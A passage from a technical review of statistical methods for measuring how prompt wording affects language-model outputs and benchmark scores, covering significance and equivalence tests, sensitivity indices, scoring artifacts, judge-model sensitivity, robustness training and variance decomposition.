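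Whether a shift is significant can also depend on the distance used. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was significant for two of the eight roles, while the energy distance was significant for all eight. One reason may be that the Jensen–Shannon divergence needs *bins*. Similarities are continuous numbers that hardly ever repeat, so without bins, $P_0$ and $P_1$ would have almost no values in common and the divergence would be close to its maximum for any two prompts. With bins of width 0.1, a fall in similarity from 0.89 to 0.81 has no effect on the divergence, but a smaller fall from 0.81 to 0.79 does because it crosses into another bin. The divergence also doesn't depend on how far apart the bins are. The energy distance is computed from the values themselves, without bins.

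A more basic problem is that the method never compares the responses to the altered prompt with each other. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time under the original prompt and always under the altered one. Two responses to the original prompt agree half the time, and a response to the original agrees with a response to the altered prompt half the time too. $P_0$ and $P_1$ are then the same apart from chance, so the test can't find the shift, however many responses the researcher collects. If the researcher swaps the two prompts, so that the one that always gets "yes" becomes the original, the shift is obvious.

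Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a measure without this gap, the *maximum mean discrepancy*. If $s$ is the similarity of two responses, $y$ and $\tilde{y}$ are responses to one prompt, and $y'$ and $\tilde{y}'$ are responses to the other, it is

$$\mathrm{MMD} = E[s(y, \tilde{y})] + E[s(y', \tilde{y}')] - 2E[s(y, y')]$$

In the example, with a similarity of 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise, this gives 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. It would give 0 if the distributions were the same. This measure doesn't require sorting outputs into bins, and a permutation test gives the p-value as before.

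Gao and colleagues tested whether companies that host a model have altered it, for example by compressing it to save money. Their test had a median power of 77% with about ten responses to each of 25 prompts. They found that 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models returned a different distribution from the original model's. The test compares two texts by counting the positions at which they have the same token, so it measures wording instead of meaning. Someone who studies prompts could use the cosine similarity of embeddings instead, but the test would then detect only changes in the average embedding.

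### Many responses and many tests

That study uses only ten responses per prompt, but its test pools 25 prompts and so uses 250 responses from each source. A researcher who wants a separate result for each question has to collect far more. With 100 questions, an original and 20 rewordings of each, and 50 responses per prompt, the total is 105,000 responses. Embedding them adds little to the cost. Rauba and colleagues put the cost of embedding 50,000 texts at $2 to $13.

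Testing many rewordings also produces false alarms. With eight roles and a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34% if none of the roles has an effect and the tests are independent. The first case study included 72 tests. About 3.6 would be significant by chance, and 18 were, so some of the shifts are almost certainly real, but the count doesn't show which ones.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.0007. This limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, but it makes real shifts harder to find. It also requires more than 1,000 shuffles, because 1,000 can't give a p-value below 0.001. A less strict alternative is the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses to check descriptions of how a model's behaviour has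 changed. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most $0.05 \times i/m$, where $i$ is its rank, and accepts that result and all those before it as real. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results are false alarms.

### Real shifts that don't matter

With enough responses, a test will detect any difference, however small. If the observed rate of "yes" falls from 51% to 49% after a rewording, the p-value is about 0.78 with 100 responses per prompt and 0.005 with 10,000. Yang and colleagues, for example, swapped the gender in 4,472 short biographies and asked Qwen3-32B whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, but the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

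Random variation also affects which shifts are statistically significant. In their medical experiment, swapping the patient's gender shifted the answers to one question by almost the same amount in two Llama models (a divergence of 0.020 in the 8B model and 0.019 in the 70B). Only the 70B model's shift was significant, because its answers vary less from run to run. Counting significant results would make the larger model look more sensitive.

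Statistical significance doesn't show what caused a shift. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt for 100 medical cases and ran permutation tests on 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 combinations, the edit changed the answers by more than sampling noise would explain. In 12 of those 14, the change was not significantly larger than the change from a paraphrase. Part of the drop from 14 combinations to 2 may come from the tests themselves, since the comparison with paraphrases uses different statistics and is stricter. Still, attributing a shift to gender or tone requires ruling out both sampling noise and the effect of rewording in general.

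### Showing that a difference is small

To show robustness, a researcher has to assume that the difference is at least as large as some margin $m$, rather than zero, and look for evidence against that assumption. This is called an *equivalence test*. The standard version consists of two one-sided tests, one against a difference of $+m$ or more and one against a difference of $-m$ or less. At the 5% level, both tests reject their hypotheses exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$.

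This takes many more responses. If ten responses to each prompt give five "yes" answers both times, the observed difference is zero, but the 90% interval still runs from about −37 to +37 points. When the true rates are both $p$, the number of responses per prompt for a power of 80% is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \cdot 2p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

The first constant comes from the 5% level. The second comes from the 20% risk of failure, which splits into 10% on each side because an estimate can be too high or too low.

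| Margin | Both rates near 50% | Both rates near 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 430 | 150 |
| 5 points | 1,700 | 620 |
| 2 points | 10,700 | 3,900 |

With 1,700 responses per prompt and rates near 50%, the interval extends about 2.8 points to either side of the estimated difference. The test therefore succeeds if the observed difference is below 2.2 points. If the true difference is 2 points, the test succeeds only about half the time, so even this sample is too small to reliably confirm that a real difference of that size is small.

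*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives similar tables for comparing a compressed model with its original, but uses 0.84 in place of 1.282. With no true difference, this gives a power of 60% instead of the stated 80%, so the sample sizes should be almost 40% larger. The tables do show how much smaller the sample can be when both models answer the same questions. The term $2p(1-p)$ then becomes the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. For MMLU this share was typically 14%, so a margin of 2 points takes about 3,000 questions with the corrected constant. The share may differ for two prompts, so a researcher would have to measure it in a pilot study.

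A difference can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models' accuracy on puzzles in English and Korean. On matched puzzles, four of 12 models had a significant difference of up to 4.8 points, but all 12 passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. Someone choosing between two models that are 3 points apart would need a much smaller margin.

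The researcher should choose the margin before seeing the data, because any result will pass if the margin is wide enough. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a margin in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin its data would support, but treats it only as an upper limit on the size of the effect. In one comparison of 33 cases, the estimated effect was −0.08 standard deviations, but the data could rule out only effects of 0.43 or more, and the paper calls the result inconclusive.

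### Indices of prompt sensitivity

Many studies summarize a model's sensitivity in a single number instead of running a test. *POSIX* uses the probabilities of whole responses. For $N$ prompts $x_i$ with the same intent, where $y_j$ is the response to $x_j$ and $L_j$ is its length in tokens, the index for one question is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{\left| \log p(y_j \mid x_i) - \log p(y_j \mid x_j) \right|}{L_j}$$

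If a one-token answer has probability 0.8 under its own prompt and 0.4 under another, that pair contributes $|\log 0.5|$, or 0.69. A model that answers at random, but with the same probabilities under every wording, correctly gets 0. On multiple-choice questions, all eight open models tested were most sensitive to changes in the template. For Llama-2-7B, the index was 1.12 for templates (the probability per token typically changed by a factor of about 3), 0.16 for paraphrases and 0.08 for spelling errors. On open-ended tasks, seven of the eight models were more sensitive to paraphrases than to templates.

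The index requires the probability that a model assigns to any given text, which many commercial services don't provide. Dividing by length can also hide important changes. If one decisive word in a 100-token response becomes 1,000 times less likely and nothing else changes, that pair contributes only 0.07.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, need only a score for each response. Their PromptSensiScore is the average difference in score between two prompts for the same question:

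$$\mathrm{PSS} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{q=1}^{M} \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |Y_q(x_i) - Y_q(x_j)|$$

Here $M$ is the number of questions and $Y_q(x_i)$ is the score on question $q$ with prompt $x_i$, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zhuo and colleagues used 12 prompts and greedy decoding, and consider a model highly robust if the index is below 0.1. This is quite strict, since a model that gets each question wrong under just one of the 12 prompts has an index of 0.17. The threshold would make little sense with sampled answers, because a model that answers every question correctly 90% of the time under every wording would have an average index of 0.18, although the wording has no effect. Liu and Chu used this index to check their hidden-state analysis.

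Errica and colleagues propose two measures for classification. Both start from $\bar{p}(c \mid x)$, the average probability of class $c$ for text $x$ over all wordings of the instruction. With $C$ classes, the measures are

$$\text{sensitivity}(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C} \sum_c \bar{p}(c \mid x) \ln \bar{p}(c \mid x)$$

$$\text{consistency}(x, x') = 1 - \mathrm{TV}\big(\bar{p}(\cdot \mid x),\, \bar{p}(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

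Their "consistency" compares two different texts from the same class, not two responses to one text. If consistency is high but the model is still sensitive to wording, rewording causes similar mistakes throughout the class, and a better prompt may fix them. For example, the ten questions to which Llama 3 was most sensitive in one dataset all asked for dates. After the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that dates belong to the class "Number", the share of correct labels for these questions across 30 wordings rose from 51% to 86%.

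Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, use a simpler *consistency rate*, the share of pairs of answers to the same question that agree.

| Index | Data required | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| POSIX | Probability of any given response under any prompt | A decisive word in a long response |
| PromptSensiScore | A score for each response | Changes from one wrong answer to another; counts sampling noise as sensitivity |
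| Errica and colleagues' sensitivity | Answers from a fixed list | Whether answers are correct; counts sampling noise as sensitivity |
| Errica and colleagues' consistency | Answers and the correct classes | A model that gives every text the same label gets a perfect score |
| SCORE's consistency rate | Final answers and a rule for matching them | Whether answers are correct; counts sampling noise as inconsistency |

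Changing the settings of one index may make little difference. Qin and colleagues tried 16 values for a threshold in their index, and the resulting model rankings had an average correlation of 0.99. Switching to another index can matter much more. Suppose two models answer two questions, each with options A to D, under four wordings. The correct answer is C for the first question and A for the second.

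| | Question 1 | Question 2 | PromptSensiScore | Errica and colleagues' sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | C, C, C, C | B, C, D, D | 0 | 0.375 |
| Model 2 | C, C, C, C | A, A, B, B | 0.33 | 0.25 |

On question 2, model 1 is wrong under every wording, so its score never changes and its PromptSensiScore is 0. Model 2 is right under two wordings and wrong under two, so its score differs in four of the six pairs of wordings. This gives 0.67 for the question and 0.33 on average. Model 1's answers to question 2 have an entropy of 1.5 bits out of a possible 2, or 0.75, and model 2's have 1 bit, or 0.5. Averaging these with the zeros for question 1 gives the last column. Model 1 is less sensitive than model 2 by the first index but more sensitive by the second. The first index is suitable for someone who cares only about correct answers, and the second for someone whose software treats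 B and D differently even when both are wrong.

None of the indices in the table comes with a p-value, and only POSIX is unaffected by answers that vary at random in the same way under every prompt. For the others, a researcher can compute the same index on repeated runs of a single prompt and use the result as a baseline. Nalbandyan and colleagues provide the numbers for such a comparison, with ten prompts in one experiment and five runs of one prompt at temperature 0.7 in another:

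| Model and benchmark | Consistency rate, ten prompts | Consistency rate, one prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B on MATH | 69.8% | 68.0% |
| Qwen-2 7B on MMLU-Pro | 49.1% | 92.5% |

For Llama, changing the prompt caused no more disagreement than rerunning the same prompt, so a consistency rate of 70% isn't evidence that the model is unusually sensitive to wording. For Qwen, the wording clearly mattered. One of the ten MMLU-Pro prompts gave unusually low scores for every model, but that prompt appears in only 20% of the pairs, so it can't explain a gap of 43 points.

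*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) builds this baseline into the index by sampling several responses to each paraphrase and computing the share of the total uncertainty that comes from the paraphrasing. A high share may matter little if the total is tiny. The formula also includes a small constant to prevent division by zero, which gives a model that always returns the same answer a share of one half. The share should therefore be reported together with the total.

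## Is the sensitivity in the model or in the way its answers are scored?

A model's score depends on the scoring method as well as on the model's responses, but most indices of prompt sensitivity attribute any change in the score to the model. On NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about stories, the usual method measures how many words a response shares with the reference answer. If the reference is "50 years", the response "Fifty years" gets only half marks. Hua, Tang and colleagues give this example in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) and argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies comes from such scoring methods and not from the models.

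### The findings that caused the concern

In 2023, Sclar, Choi and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, a method that varies only superficial features of a prompt, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. They found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats, though gaps that large were not typical. *State of What Art?* covered 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million instances, and found that paraphrasing changed the ranking of the models as well as their scores. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* reported a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 9.4% with the worst. In the Llama-2-chat family, the spread across prompts was slightly larger at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis that reviews these studies.

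### Changing the scoring method

Researchers often score multiple-choice tests by *log-likelihood*. The scoring program computes how probable each option is as a continuation of the prompt and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, without having the model write an answer. This works well only if the model would have answered in that form. One of Hua and colleagues' templates asks for the reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction gives nearly all the probability to "I" as the first word. If the program looks for a letter straight after the prompt, it compares four tiny probabilities whose order may have little to do with the answer the model would have written.

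Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. Four models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three were commercial, from OpenAI and Google. The multiple-choice templates, which GPT-4o helped to write, differ in the instruction, the option labels and the reply format they ask for. The researchers scored the models with each benchmark's conventional method, where one existed, and also with an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's responses. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer.

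With log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2-9B's score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its average was 90.3% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which must be a mistake, because 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't differ by more than about 2.5 points.

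The models' rankings also became more stable. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and averaged the Spearman correlations between the rankings. This average is 1 if the order is always the same and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | LLM judge, same models | LLM judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
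| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The fair comparison is between the first two columns of numbers. On the three multiple-choice tests, the conventional figure covers only the four open models, and a high correlation is easier to reach with seven models than with four. If two neighbouring models swap places, the correlation falls to 0.80 in a ranking of four but only to 0.96 in a ranking of seven. In the fair comparison for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the judge raised the correlation from 0.15 to 0.50, but the order of the four open models still depended heavily on the template.

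On MATH, the conventional scoring program produced rankings as stable as the judge's, so stable scores don't require a lenient judge. The program simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether two are equal. But the MATH templates also vary less than the others. They surround each problem with short phrases such as "Problem:" and "Solution:", in only eight distinct combinations, although the worked examples in the prompt also change.

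Hua and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that newer models have become more robust. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to 1.8. Their argument is convincing for average scores on multiple-choice tests, because a 28-point spread that almost disappears when the judge scores the answers can't come from differences in what users would have been told.

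### Stable averages and changing answers

A model's average accuracy can stay stable across templates while individual answers change between right and wrong. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The model was either right under every template or wrong under every template for 73% of the questions. This share was 88% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 52% for GPQA Diamond. For the other 27% of questions, and 48% on GPQA Diamond, at least one template changed whether the model was right. Hua and colleagues still take these results as evidence that templates hardly affect correctness.

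Those percentages exaggerate the effect of a single rewording, because a question counts if even one of the 12 templates deviates. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, gives a better estimate. It was 0.77 on ARC-Challenge. At an accuracy of 90%, two templates with unrelated results would disagree on 18% of questions (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). With a kappa of 0.77, they disagree 77% less often, on about 4% of questions. On GPQA Diamond, where kappa was 0.67, the same calculation gives disagreement on 12% to 16% of questions for any accuracy between 25% and 50%.

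Such changes can come from two effects. The *prompt main effect* is how much a template raises or lowers the average score over all items. The *item-by-prompt interaction* is any further change in which items the model gets right. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2 had almost no main effect once the judge scored its answers, so most of the remaining changes were interaction, with gains on some questions cancelling losses on others.

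Sadrieh measures how much of the sensitivity this cancellation hides. Let $s_{jl}$ be the score on item $j$ with template $l$, $m$ the number of items, and $\bar{s}_l$ the average score of template $l$. The *interaction fraction* is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\max_l \bar{s}_l - \min_l \bar{s}_l}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} \left(\max_l s_{jl} - \min_l s_{jl}\right)}$$

The numerator is the gap between the best and worst templates' scores on the whole dataset. The denominator is the average of the gaps on each item. Suppose there are 100 items and ten templates, and each template fails on one item, a different one for each template. Every template scores 99%, so the numerator is 0. Ten items have a gap of 1 and the other 90 have a gap of 0, so the denominator is 0.1. Their ratio is 0, and the interaction fraction is 100%.

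Across four models with up to 8 billion parameters and 11 datasets, the fraction averaged 54%. It was 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly every item, and above 70% on two other tasks. Comparing only the best and worst templates would therefore miss about half of the variation in these models. The fraction depends on the number of templates, because an item is more likely to deviate on at least one of them when there are more.

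Greedy decoding also limits Hua and colleagues' conclusion, because it can hide a large shift in the output distribution and exaggerate a tiny one. They also report no repeated runs, so some of the changes on single items may come from variation between runs, not from the wording.

The set of variants is narrow too. The templates change the text around a question but not the question itself, and they include no typos or reordered options. On ARC-Challenge, more than 100 templates gave much the same result as 12, which supports the claim for rewritten instructions but not for other kinds of variation.

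### Is a wrong format a wrong answer?

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives an example in which rewording the prompt changes the format of the reply but not the diagnosis. The prompt describes a patient and asks for a reply in JSON, a structured format that programs can read, with the labels "answer" and "explanation". After a change of vocabulary in the prompt, the model still gave the correct diagnosis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but under the label "My answer is". A hospital program that looks for the label "answer" would miss the diagnosis in the second reply, even though a doctor would read the same diagnosis in both.

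The model is therefore robust to this change if the target is medical knowledge, but it has failed if the target is working software. A judge told to ignore the format would miss that failure.

A reply in the wrong format is the model's error only if the prompt asked for the right one. Here it did, so the model failed to follow an instruction. A model that begins its reply with "I" because the template requires it has made no error, even if the scoring program expected a letter. Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by reporting separate scores for content and format. Suppose a model gives the right answer 90% of the time under two wordings, but uses the right format every time under the first and only two-thirds of the time under the second. If format errors are equally common among right and wrong answers, a program that marks misformatted answers wrong would report 90% and 60%. A reader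 who saw only those scores would probably conclude that the second wording had made the model worse at the task.

### Judges react to wording too

If a judge model replaces the scoring program, the wording of the judge's own instructions may affect the result. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested this on 25 judges, including several models from 2026. Each of its 880 items has two wordings of the instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". Each judge received each wording twice. To allow for sampling noise, the researchers subtracted the rate of agreement between exact repeats from the rate of agreement between the two wordings.

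Rewording the prompt reduced agreement by an average of 18 points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The loss was 6 points for judging whether a statement was true, 5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Models from one company tend to share weaknesses, so the researchers grouped the judges by company when they tested these averages. Only the losses for coherence and truth were then reliably larger than 2 points, the researchers' threshold for an effect that matters. The judges had to choose from a short list of verdicts, so the changes can't be due to a scorer failing to recognize a correct answer in unusual words.

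Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same coherence rating in 92% of exact repeats but only 74% of reworded pairs. DeepSeek V4 Flash dropped only 5 points, from 67% to 62%, but its smaller drop doesn't show that it is a better judge, because its ratings already varied so much between exact repeats that rewording could reduce agreement only a little further. Bellibatlu and colleagues left such cases out of their averages. They did not have anyone independently check that the paired instructions ask for the same judgement, so some of the drops could reflect small differences in meaning.

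These results don't refute Hua and colleagues, whose judge had an easier task because it could see the correct answer. On the three multiple-choice tests, the judge agreed almost perfectly with the human majority. Agreement was lower on NarrativeQA (a kappa of 0.67), but the human raters agreed with each other only about as well. The choice of judge mattered in one case, where the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on ARC-Challenge was 2.0 points when the model judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

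Judges are less reliable when they have no reference answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent judging prompts on ten questions, with 20 runs per prompt. Switching prompts changed which response won the majority of runs on two questions for GPT-4o-mini and on three for GPT-4.1-mini. Ten questions are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but taking the majority over 20 runs should remove much of the random variation.

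A judge's instructions can also force it to give different scores to answers of nearly equal quality. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,000 instructions and ten rewrites of each, or 132,000 prompts in total. One model answered every prompt once, and another, Grok-4-fast, scored the 11 answers for each instruction from 1 to 100. Grok-4-fast's instructions required it to use the entire scale and to give different scores for even subtle differences, so 11 almost equally good answers would still get a spread of scores. Some of the rewrites also made the request vaguer or added unrelated text, so not all of them preserved its meaning.

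Xie and colleagues' main finding is that instructions with higher average scores have a smaller standard deviation across rewrites ($R^2$ = 0.70). They call this a scaling law and suggest that performance and robustness have common causes. But occasional failures would produce the same pattern. If all 11 answers score 90, the mean is 90 and the standard deviation is 0. If one scores 30 instead, the mean falls to 84.5 and the standard deviation rises to about 17. This happens whether the wording caused the failure or it happened by chance in the model's single attempt.

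They also built a program that adds technical terms and explicit directions to prompts. For programming tasks, the standard deviation of the judge's scores fell from 13.0 to 7.7 and the mean rose from 77 to 83. For creative writing, the standard deviation also fell, but the mean dropped from 79 to 73. In one example, the program turns a request for a function that sorts a list into a request for a particular sorting method, QuickSort. So at least some of the added stability comes from asking for something more specific.

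### Models released in 2026

Typing errors still lower the scores of recent models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one character in 10% of the words of each prompt. Replacing characters with ones from neighbouring keys lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 90.8% to 81.5%. With its reasoning mode on, accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Swapping two adjacent characters lowered accuracy less in both modes.

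Part of this loss comes from the scoring. If a typo in an arithmetic problem turns "48" into "84", the correct answer changes but the answer key doesn't, so a model that solves the new problem correctly gets no credit. In four open models, swapping characters in school mathematics problems turned 77% of previously correct answers into wrong ones when the swaps affected a number, and 33% when they affected only words. The errors caused by misspelled words are better evidence of fragility, because a human reader could usually recover the intended word.

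Clean paraphrases seem to do less harm, but the tests are small. *Magenta* (2026) reports that rewording the 30 AIME 2026 competition problems lowered the accuracy of K2-Horizon-375B from 90.0% to 86.7%, a net loss of one problem, and that of a 7-billion-parameter version from 80% to 70%, a net loss of three. Answer matching is an unlikely cause because the answers are whole numbers, but Yuan and colleagues' experiments with hardware showed that differences of this size can also arise between runs of the same prompt.

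*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models what they would attend to first in situations such as rain falling on both a painting and a dog in a waterproof coat. Across 262 paraphrased prompts, the study found no statistically reliable shift in how often the models chose the living subject, though it could have missed a small one.

Reasoning has no consistent effect either. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), models scored how well a robot had carried out an instruction, and the researchers paraphrased the instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores more robust to the paraphrases and Claude Sonnet 4.6's less robust.

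### What training can remove

Developers can try to remove a model's sensitivity to prompt wording through training. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared several ways of doing this on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 48 datasets, each with several human-written templates, and tested them on 11 datasets from other tasks.

Training on many templates instead of one helped the worst templates most, at least in the two smallest models. For Llama3.2-1B, the score under the worst template rose from 0.21 to 0.36 when each training batch used a single template but the template changed from batch to batch. Still, with scores averaged over the four models, the gap between the best and worst templates ranged from 57% of average performance with ordinary single-template training to 40% with a method that puts all templates for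 an example into the same batch. Training on many templates therefore removed less than a third of the relative gap, and the method with the smallest gap achieved it partly by lowering the best scores.

The researchers measured performance by how many words the response shared with the expected answer, a kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues distrust. Bad formatting probably doesn't explain most of the gap, though, because the trained models' responses kept to the expected format in the samples Sadrieh read for the thesis, which uses the same models and datasets.

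Log-likelihood scoring mostly made the gaps smaller, the opposite of what Hua and colleagues found. For Qwen3-8B with single-template training, the gap was 34 points by word overlap and 7 by log-likelihood. One likely reason is that these models had learned to reply with one of the listed options, so the scoring program compared answers they might actually have given. Another is that accuracy had little room to fall, since the models averaged between 47% and 59% by log-likelihood and guessing would give about 42% on these datasets. Log-likelihood scoring can therefore exaggerate or hide sensitivity, depending on the experiment.

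Two of the methods add a second training objective. PPCL penalizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the output distributions for different templates. On new examples of the training tasks, the divergence in Llama3.2-1B was 0.024 after PPCL and 0.109 after single-template training. On unseen tasks, it was higher after PPCL (0.088) than after single-template training (0.070). The consistency learned across familiar templates didn't carry over to new ones.

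CoIN instead trains the model to give similar hidden states to different wordings of the same example and dissimilar ones to different examples. It achieved a large separation at the end of the correct answer, where the objective is applied during training. On the Llama models, the separation at the end of the prompt, where the model starts its own answer, was no better than with simpler methods. In the thesis, when Sadrieh moved the objective to the end of the prompt for the two smallest models, the separation there increased greatly, but accuracy and robustness did not improve.

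Different templates may also interfere with each other during training. Each template yields a small change to every parameter of the model, and for 57% of the parameters in Llama3.2-1B, at least two templates yielded changes in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages these changes. Sadrieh's *Prompt-TIES* discards the smallest ones, finds the direction with the larger total change, and averages only the changes in that direction. If three templates yield changes of +3, +2 and −4, the ordinary average is 0.33, while Prompt-TIES uses 2.5.

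This roughly halved the variance of each item's score across templates in the two smallest models, counting only items that the model could solve with at least one template. It had no such advantage in the two 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters. Lower variance also doesn't guarantee better answers. Sadrieh examined six questions on which an ordinarily trained Llama3.2-1B had varied most. With Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way under every template, but one of those four answers was wrong.

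## How much of the uncertainty in a benchmark score comes from the prompt?

A benchmark score often comes with a margin of error, such as 72% ± 4 points. The margin usually accounts only for the limited number of questions, or only for the variation between repeated runs. If another wording of the prompt would have given 66%, that margin is too small. Researchers measure how much uncertainty the prompt adds by splitting the variance of the score into parts and working out how each part shrinks when they add questions, prompts or runs.

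### The law of total variance

Suppose a model answers a randomly chosen question $x$ once and gets a score $Y$ of 1 or 0. Let $m(x)$ be its average score on that question over many runs, and $\mu$ its average over all questions. The deviation of a single score from the overall average then has two parts:

$$Y - \mu = \big(m(x) - \mu\big) + \big(Y - m(x)\big)$$

To get the variance, square both sides and take the average. The product of the two parts drops out because $Y - m(x)$ averages to zero for every question. This leaves the law of total variance:

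$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(m(x)\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x)\big]$$

Wang calls the first term *data noise*, because it comes from the choice of questions, and the second *prediction noise*, because it comes from the model's varying answers to the same question. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 50% chance on the other half, for an average of 70%. Each group's accuracy is 0.2 from the average, so data noise contributes $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Prediction noise contributes the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.17. The total of 0.21 equals 0.7 × 0.3, the variance of any right-or-wrong score with an average of 70%.

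With $N$ questions and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the benchmark score is the data noise divided by $N$ plus the prediction noise divided by $NK$. In the example, 100 questions give a standard error of 4.6 points with one run and 2.4 points with ten. More runs can't bring the error below 2 points, because they don't add questions.

Whether data noise matters depends on the claim being made. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguish two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, 2026). *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the specific questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on all questions of that kind. Prediction noise affects estimates of both, but data noise matters only for generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore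 differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's summary, *New Report*.

The summary also shows that the split reveals a difference that the average scores hide. The tested models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logical arguments. Their results varied less between runs of the same problem on the table problems than on the logical arguments, but varied more from one problem to another.

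Wang measured both kinds of noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models answer the same questions, subtracting their scores question by question removes much of the data noise, because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions. Most of the remaining noise is typically prediction noise, which averaging over repeated runs reduces. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two models that each score around 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the researcher treats their results as unrelated. Pairing the questions and averaging over many runs lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

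### Adding prompts to the model

With the prompt main effect and the item-by-prompt interaction included, the score on item $i$ under prompt $v$ in run $r$ is

$$Y_{ivr} = \mu + \alpha_i + \phi_v + (\alpha\phi)_{iv} + \rho_{ivr}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ measures how easy the item is, $\phi_v$ is the prompt main effect, $(\alpha\phi)_{iv}$ is the interaction and $\rho_{ivr}$ is sampling noise. If these effects are independent, their variances add up. For the average over $N$ items, $V$ prompts and $R$ runs of every combination, the variance is

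$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_\phi^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{\alpha\phi}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_\rho^2}{NVR}$$

Each variance is divided by the number of separate draws in the average. A test with 5,000 items and one prompt has 5,000 draws of item difficulty but only one draw of the prompt main effect, so adding items doesn't change the second term.

Wang lists prompt formatting among the possible sources of prediction noise, which averages out over questions. But the noise averages out only if each question gets its own random draw. A model's training seed affects all its answers together, so its effect doesn't average out in the same way. The same is true of a single prompt wording shared by all questions.

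Suppose the item variance is 0.2, roughly the figure for a model with 72% accuracy, and the prompt main effect has a standard deviation of 2 points, or a variance of 0.0004. This example ignores interaction and sampling noise. With 500 items and one prompt, the items contribute 0.2/500 = 0.0004 to the variance of the score, the same as the prompt. A researcher who leaves out the prompt variance calculates a standard error of 2 points and a 95% interval of ±3.9 points. The actual standard error is $\sqrt{0.0008}$, or 2.8 points. The interval therefore extends only 1.39 standard errors to each side, and it contains the model's average score over all wordings 83% of the time instead of 95%.

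| Items | Prompts | Standard error without the prompt term | Actual standard error | Coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 83% |
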